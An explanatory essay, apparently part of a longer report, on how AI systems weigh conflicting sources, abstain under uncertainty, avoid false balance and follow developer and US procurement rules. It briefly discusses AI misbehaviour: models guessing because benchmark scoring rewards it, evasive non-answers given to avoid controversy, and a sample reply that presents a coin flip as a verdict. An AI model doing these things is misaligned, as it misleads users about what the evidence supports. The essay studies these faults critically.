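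When nine open models answered without written reasoning, they gave the 64 tosses as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses if the tosses were listed, and 9 to 151 if they were summarised. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no more accurate than the smallest. Three of the models also answered after written reasoning. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and worked from the total, and they then gave the 64 tosses as much weight as 58 to 67 in either form. When a model miscounted, its answer matched the wrong count.

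The same study also tested a form of testimony, in which a source with a stated accuracy of 95% or 55% reported the coin's probability of heads and new tosses followed. An ideal observer would discount the less accurate source from the start and abandon either source once the tosses contradicted it. Of six models tested without written reasoning, only Qwen3-32B did both. Llama-3.1-8B kept to the source's figure after 16 new tosses, but revised it when the researchers asked about the next toss instead of the next hundred. Both questions have the same answer, so whether the model treated the report as evidence or as a rule depended only on the wording.

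Pradhan and Goley ran four models with and without reasoning, and in both cases impossible statistics had almost the same influence as valid ones. The coin task may be easier because the written total leads directly to the answer. In the workplace chats, a model can write that an interval is suspicious without deciding how much less weight to give the analyst.

This suggests that an AI system should write down each source's track record and the origin of each report, then combine the reports with an explicit rule, such as adding log-odds. The experiments support parts of this procedure, since written counts corrected the coin estimates and a general rule made two Qwen models use track records. None of them tested the whole procedure on real documents, where the system would also have to estimate how reliable each source is and work out which reports share an origin.

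## What to answer when the question stays unsettled

Even a system that weighs its sources well will often end up unsure. In the first worked example, two conflicting reports left a claim 63% likely to be true. The system could then say yes, report the 63%, give a range of probabilities, describe who holds which view and why, or abstain (decline to pick an answer). The best choice depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be.

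### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow set out the standard rule for abstaining in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the best answer has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is no more than c, or

p ≥ 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2, where c is the penalty for abstaining and a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. The system says yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, says no if it is below 20%, and abstains in between. At 63% it should abstain, but if c were 0.4, the threshold would be 60% and it should say yes. Once c reaches 0.5, abstaining is never better than answering, because one of the two answers always has a probability of at least 50%. With more possible answers,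 the most probable one can be below 50%. If three answers have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the system should abstain unless c is at least 0.6.

The same paper points out that the system doesn't need an exact probability. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. This helps when the system has only a range. In the earlier example of two agreeing sources, the claim was 84.5% likely if they were independent and 70% likely if one had copied the other. If the threshold is 65%, the system can answer without finding out which is true, but if it is 80%, the system should first investigate whether one source copied the other.

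*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which is impossible in practice. Small errors are often harmless, but overconfidence can do harm. Suppose a system assigns 90% probability to answers that are right 70% of the time. With c = 0.2, it will answer all of those questions, for an average penalty of 0.3, when the penalty for abstaining would have been 0.2. Correcting the overconfidence requires some questions with known answers.

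### Stakes, delay and decisions that someone must make

The cost of abstaining can vary from question to question, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which it does. Chow's rule sets the cost of an error at 1, so c is the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of being wrong. Suppose two old plans disagree about which side of a garden a gas pipe runs along. The costs below are invented.

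| Situation | Cost of a wrong answer | Cost of abstaining | c | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner wants to dig and can wait for a survey | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 95% |
| The owner must dig soon to stop a flood | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The owner is placing a shed that is easy to move | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 50% |

An irreversible mistake usually does more harm, which lowers c and raises the threshold. The threshold falls when an answer is urgent, because abstaining then does more harm.

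If the owner has to dig immediately on one side or the other, abstaining leaves the choice to the owner, and c becomes the owner's chance of being wrong. An owner who would choose correctly 55% of the time gives c = 0.45, so the system should answer if it is at least 55% sure. If the owner helped lay the pipe and would be right 90% of the time, the system should answer only if it is at least 90% sure.

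One of the two possible mistakes can also do more harm than the other. Suppose a driver loses 100 minutes if the system wrongly says that a petrol station has fuel, and 20 minutes if it wrongly says that the station has run out. Phoning the station takes 10 minutes. The system should say that there is fuel only if the chance of a shortage is at most 10%, since 0.10 × 100 = 10. It should say that the station has run out if the chance of a shortage is at least 50%, since the chance that there is fuel is then at most 50%, and 0.50 × 20 = 10. If the chance of a shortage is between 10% and 50%, it should tell the driver to phone.

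A probability lets the user judge how much harm each possible error would do, whereas a bare verdict builds in the system's guess. A probability is therefore usually the better answer when the system doesn't know what the user plans to do, or when many people with different plans will read the same reply. It is less useful to someone who needs an instruction or who will take "63%" to mean "yes".

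### Three questions and three kinds of answer

The best form of answer also depends on why the question is open.

When a health effect is contested, nobody knows the answer yet. In July 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed the sweetener aspartame as possibly carcinogenic. On the same day, a joint expert committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization left its recommended daily limit unchanged. The agency considers whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while the committee considers how much people can safely consume. A system asked whether aspartame causes cancer should separate these questions and report the committee's conclusion about ordinary amounts. If it gives a probability that such amounts cause any cancers, a range is better than a single figure, because the estimate depends on how one treats studies in which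 heavy sweetener users differed from other people in weight and health. It should also mention that new studies could change the answer.

Nobody will ever be able to check who fired first at Lexington. Any probability would depend mostly on how independent the depositions were, which nobody can measure now. The most useful reply states what both sides accepted, explains that each side's witnesses blamed the other and had reason to, and says that nobody knows who fired first, which is an accurate report of the evidence.

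Whether euthanasia should be legal may have no correct answer. If it has none, Chow's rule doesn't apply, because no answer would be an error. Someone who believes moral questions have correct answers could assign a probability to one, but would still have to persuade others about what counts as evidence. The system can describe the main positions, who holds them and why. It can also pick out the factual claims in the dispute, such as those about how often patients who request euthanasia change their minds, and treat them like any others.

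### Admitting ignorance and avoiding the question

Suspending judgment is justified when the best answer is still below the threshold after a reasonable search. It becomes evasion when the evidence supports an answer and the system withholds it, perhaps to avoid annoying one side. Abstaining on every question would prevent all errors, but it can lead to a larger total penalty than answering. Suppose a system would be right on 90 of 100 questions, each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and each abstention carries a penalty c of 0.2. Answering them all gives a total penalty of 10, while abstaining on them all gives 20.

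One common evasion is to abstain on a whole question when only part of it is open. Historians are uncertain about the first shot, but a system should still say clearly how many militiamen died. Another evasion is to demand more evidence for unwelcome conclusions. Testers can check for this by switching which side the evidence favours while keeping its strength the same. If the system answers in one case and calls the matter complicated in the other, the amount of evidence it requires depends on the politics of the conclusion.

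Many systems have the opposite fault and answer when they should abstain. Most of the 13 models in the experiment with invented sources almost never chose "cannot be answered", although nothing favoured either side. In 2025, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues built a larger test, AbstentionBench, from 20 datasets that include questions nobody knows the answer to. They found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. Those models are now old, but one likely cause is more general. A test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention treats the last two as equally bad. This sets c at 1, so a model that learns from such tests should always guess.

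A single verdict can also hide the fact that the model was guessing. HealthDay (2026) reported a study in which Mesut Cicek and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether more than 700 research claims were true or false. It was right about 80% of the time, which the researchers adjusted to 60% to account for lucky guesses ((0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6). They also asked each question ten times in identical words, and in several cases ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times. A user who asked once would have received a confident verdict either way. Repeating a question is therefore an easy way to find cases where a system should abstain, but consistent answers prove little, since a model can repeat the same misconception every time.

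### Equal time and due weight

A system that describes the views on a question has to decide how much space to give each one. Giving equal space to views with unequal support is called false balance. If 90 of 100 informed sources accept a claim but the reply presents one supporter and one opponent, a reader could reasonably conclude that opinion is evenly split.

Stating how many people take each side may not fully correct this impression. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler told participants how many economists on a panel took each side of various issues, and also let some participants read one comment from each side. Those who read the comments saw less difference between issues on which the panel largely agreed and issues on which it was divided, although both groups had the same counts.

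Wikipedia's alternative is due weight, which means editors are supposed to represent significant viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of how popular those viewpoints are with the public or the editors. They can leave a tiny minority's view out of a general article.

In 2012 the historian Timothy Messer-Kruse described a drawback of proportional weight. Wikipedia's article on the trial that followed the 1886 Haymarket bombing in Chicago said that the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting the defendants with the bomb. Messer-Kruse had found a great deal of testimony in the trial records, but editors reversed his corrections because most published histories agreed with the article. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, argues that editors' choice of which sources count as reliable favours one side in politics, so proportional weight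 reproduces that bias.

In the Haymarket case, the problem is that sources copy one another. If the errors within each camp have a correlation of 0.5, 90 sources count as 1.98 independent ones and 10 sources count as 1.82, so the two camps have almost the same amount of evidence. An answer should therefore give each view space in proportion to its independent support, although that is harder to measure than the number of sources. Wikipedia's editors have some reason to follow the majority, because a lone expert who contradicts a field is still usually wrong and the editors are volunteers who often can't judge the original records. An AI system that can read the trial transcript has less reason to do so. It could report what most histories say, add that a historian who examined the records disputes it, and check whether the transcript contains the testimony.

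### Audits of chatbots

Recent audits give only indirect evidence about false balance. HealthDay (2026) summarised one by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, who put health questions that attract misinformation to five popular chatbots. Two experts rated 49.6% of the responses as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. The study appeared in April 2026 but tested models from February 2025, so the rates may be out of date. They also cover every kind of fault and don't measure how common false balance was.

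In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, measured how even-handedly models respond to political prompts. It gave them pairs of prompts from opposing sides and had other models judge whether the two responses were equally good. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. All these models have since been superseded.

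The scores depend on what the judge accepts as balanced. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Claude's stricter reading is better for this purpose, since otherwise a model could raise its score by saying less. But the test can't detect false balance under any reading, because it measures whether the two sides get equal treatment, not whether the evidence for them is equal.

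### Keeping annotators' disagreement

The same choice between one verdict and a description arises when people label data for training or testing AI systems. Suppose six of ten annotators call a comment offensive. The majority label is "offensive", just as it would be if all ten had agreed. The alternative is to keep the distribution, 60% to 40%.

This changes what a model learns. A common training method penalises a model by −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the recorded label. With the single label, the penalty is lowest at q = 1, so the model learns to be certain. With the distribution, the average penalty is

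−(0.6 × ln q + 0.4 × ln(1 − q)),

which is lowest at q = 0.6. The model then learns to predict how divided people are.

Joshua Peterson and colleagues tested this in 2019 on 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, with about 50 labels for each. They trained image classifiers on the share of people who chose each label. These classifiers were more accurate than ones trained on single labels when tested on images unlike their training data, and they were harder to fool with deliberately altered images. Each photograph has a right answer, so the disagreements mostly marked pictures that were hard to make out. The case for keeping the full distribution of labels is stronger when annotators apply different standards, as they may when judging offensive comments, because a majority label then discards a view that may be reasonable.

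The main objection is that some disagreement is plain error. If one label in ten is a random click, a comment that everyone considers harmless will still get about 5% of "offensive" labels, and a model trained on the distribution will learn to predict a minority that doesn't exist. If the system knows the rate of random clicks, it can correct for them:

true share = (observed share − 0.05) / 0.9.

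The formula changes a 5% share to 0% but a 60% share only to 61%, so random error matters most where the minority is small. Annotators can also misunderstand the instructions in the same way, which the formula doesn't correct.

In 2024, Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues proposed another way to separate labelling errors from real variation. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each label. They later reviewed all the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer found their reasons valid, and as real variation if they stood by it. This method needs no answer key, but it catches only mistakes that annotators recognise on review.

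The share of people who believe a claim is not the probability that the claim is true. If 65% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, a model can predict that split accurately and should still answer "Harrisburg". A system should weigh the distribution of opinion as evidence on a factual question, and give it as the answer only when the question is about what people think.

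### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers now publish rules for contested questions. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, separates factual questions from moral ones. The model should answer factual questions from reliable evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context without taking a stance. Fundamental human rights violations such as genocide and slavery are an exception, and the model should clearly state that they are wrong.

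OpenAI wants the model to give each perspective on a topic attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". This is close to due weight, but it combines two standards that can conflict. When a popular view has little evidence, the rule doesn't specify which standard should prevail. OpenAI also rules out "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists, and regards refusing to discuss a polarising subject as an agenda of its own. In a less helpful sample reply, the assistant flips an imaginary coin and announces "YES" when a user insists that it pick a side in a debate. This is fine as a joke, but anyone who quotes the verdict without mentioning the coin flip will pass on a random answer as an opinion.

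According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A system that accepts such a premise can take a side in a dispute by accident. For example, if it simply answers "Why did the militia fire first at Lexington?", it has adopted the London Gazette's account without weighing the testimony.

OpenAI defends this restraint partly as a limit on its own power. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. Critics doubt that neutrality avoids this. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* calls it naive or disingenuous to imply that "important context" can be separated from controversy. This is a fair criticism, since someone has to choose which context to include.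 It applies less to questions such as how much weight a trial's evidence deserves, because the system can show its reasons and the user can check them.

Under Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it, and giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy counts as a failure of honesty. This is nearly the same as the distinction between justified abstention and evasion. The constitution also allows Claude's confidence to differ from official scientific and government positions if the evidence supports that, which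 leaves more to the model's judgment than a due-weight rule does.

Anthropic separately asks Claude to represent multiple perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. A fair description of those perspectives may be enough on a moral question, but on an empirical question the evidence can clearly favour one answer before experts agree on it.

Anthropic uses Claude's constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, finds it unclear where the guidelines come from and which take priority. It also asks how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic will affect what Claude tells researchers investigating the company, or users who want to compare Claude with its competitors. Claude is an interested source on those questions,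 so readers should discount its testimony as much as they would a company-funded drug study.

### US federal purchasing rules

A US executive order of July 2025 established two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum by Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, explains how agencies should apply the principles and requires them to include the principles in new contracts for language models. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there, and it expires after two years unless the director extends it.

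The first principle requires a model to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Agencies can ask vendors how a model's instructions deal with information that is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". These categories roughly correspond to missing evidence, conflicting evidence and questions of value. Agencies can also ask for scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, which would help show whether a model is more uncertain about the ambiguous ones.

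Agencies can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct violations. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the Defense Department gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that appears to break the rules.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has since softened the wording in its own contracts. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), its new clause appeared on 28 September and takes effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the GSA dropped the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the duty to acknowledge uncertainty remains.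 The government can still test models for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend their use at any time.

*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collects reactions to the clause. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, thought the shorter clause left less opportunity for political misuse but warned that an administration could still interpret accuracy and objectivity broadly enough to pressure a vendor.

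The duty to acknowledge uncertainty has the same weakness. Neither the memorandum nor the quoted clause explains how to decide whether reliable information is contradictory. An official could fault a model for being too certain or for false balance, depending on whether the official trusts a dissenting source. In either case, the vendor could defend itself better if the system had recorded which sources it counted, how it weighed them and what threshold it used.
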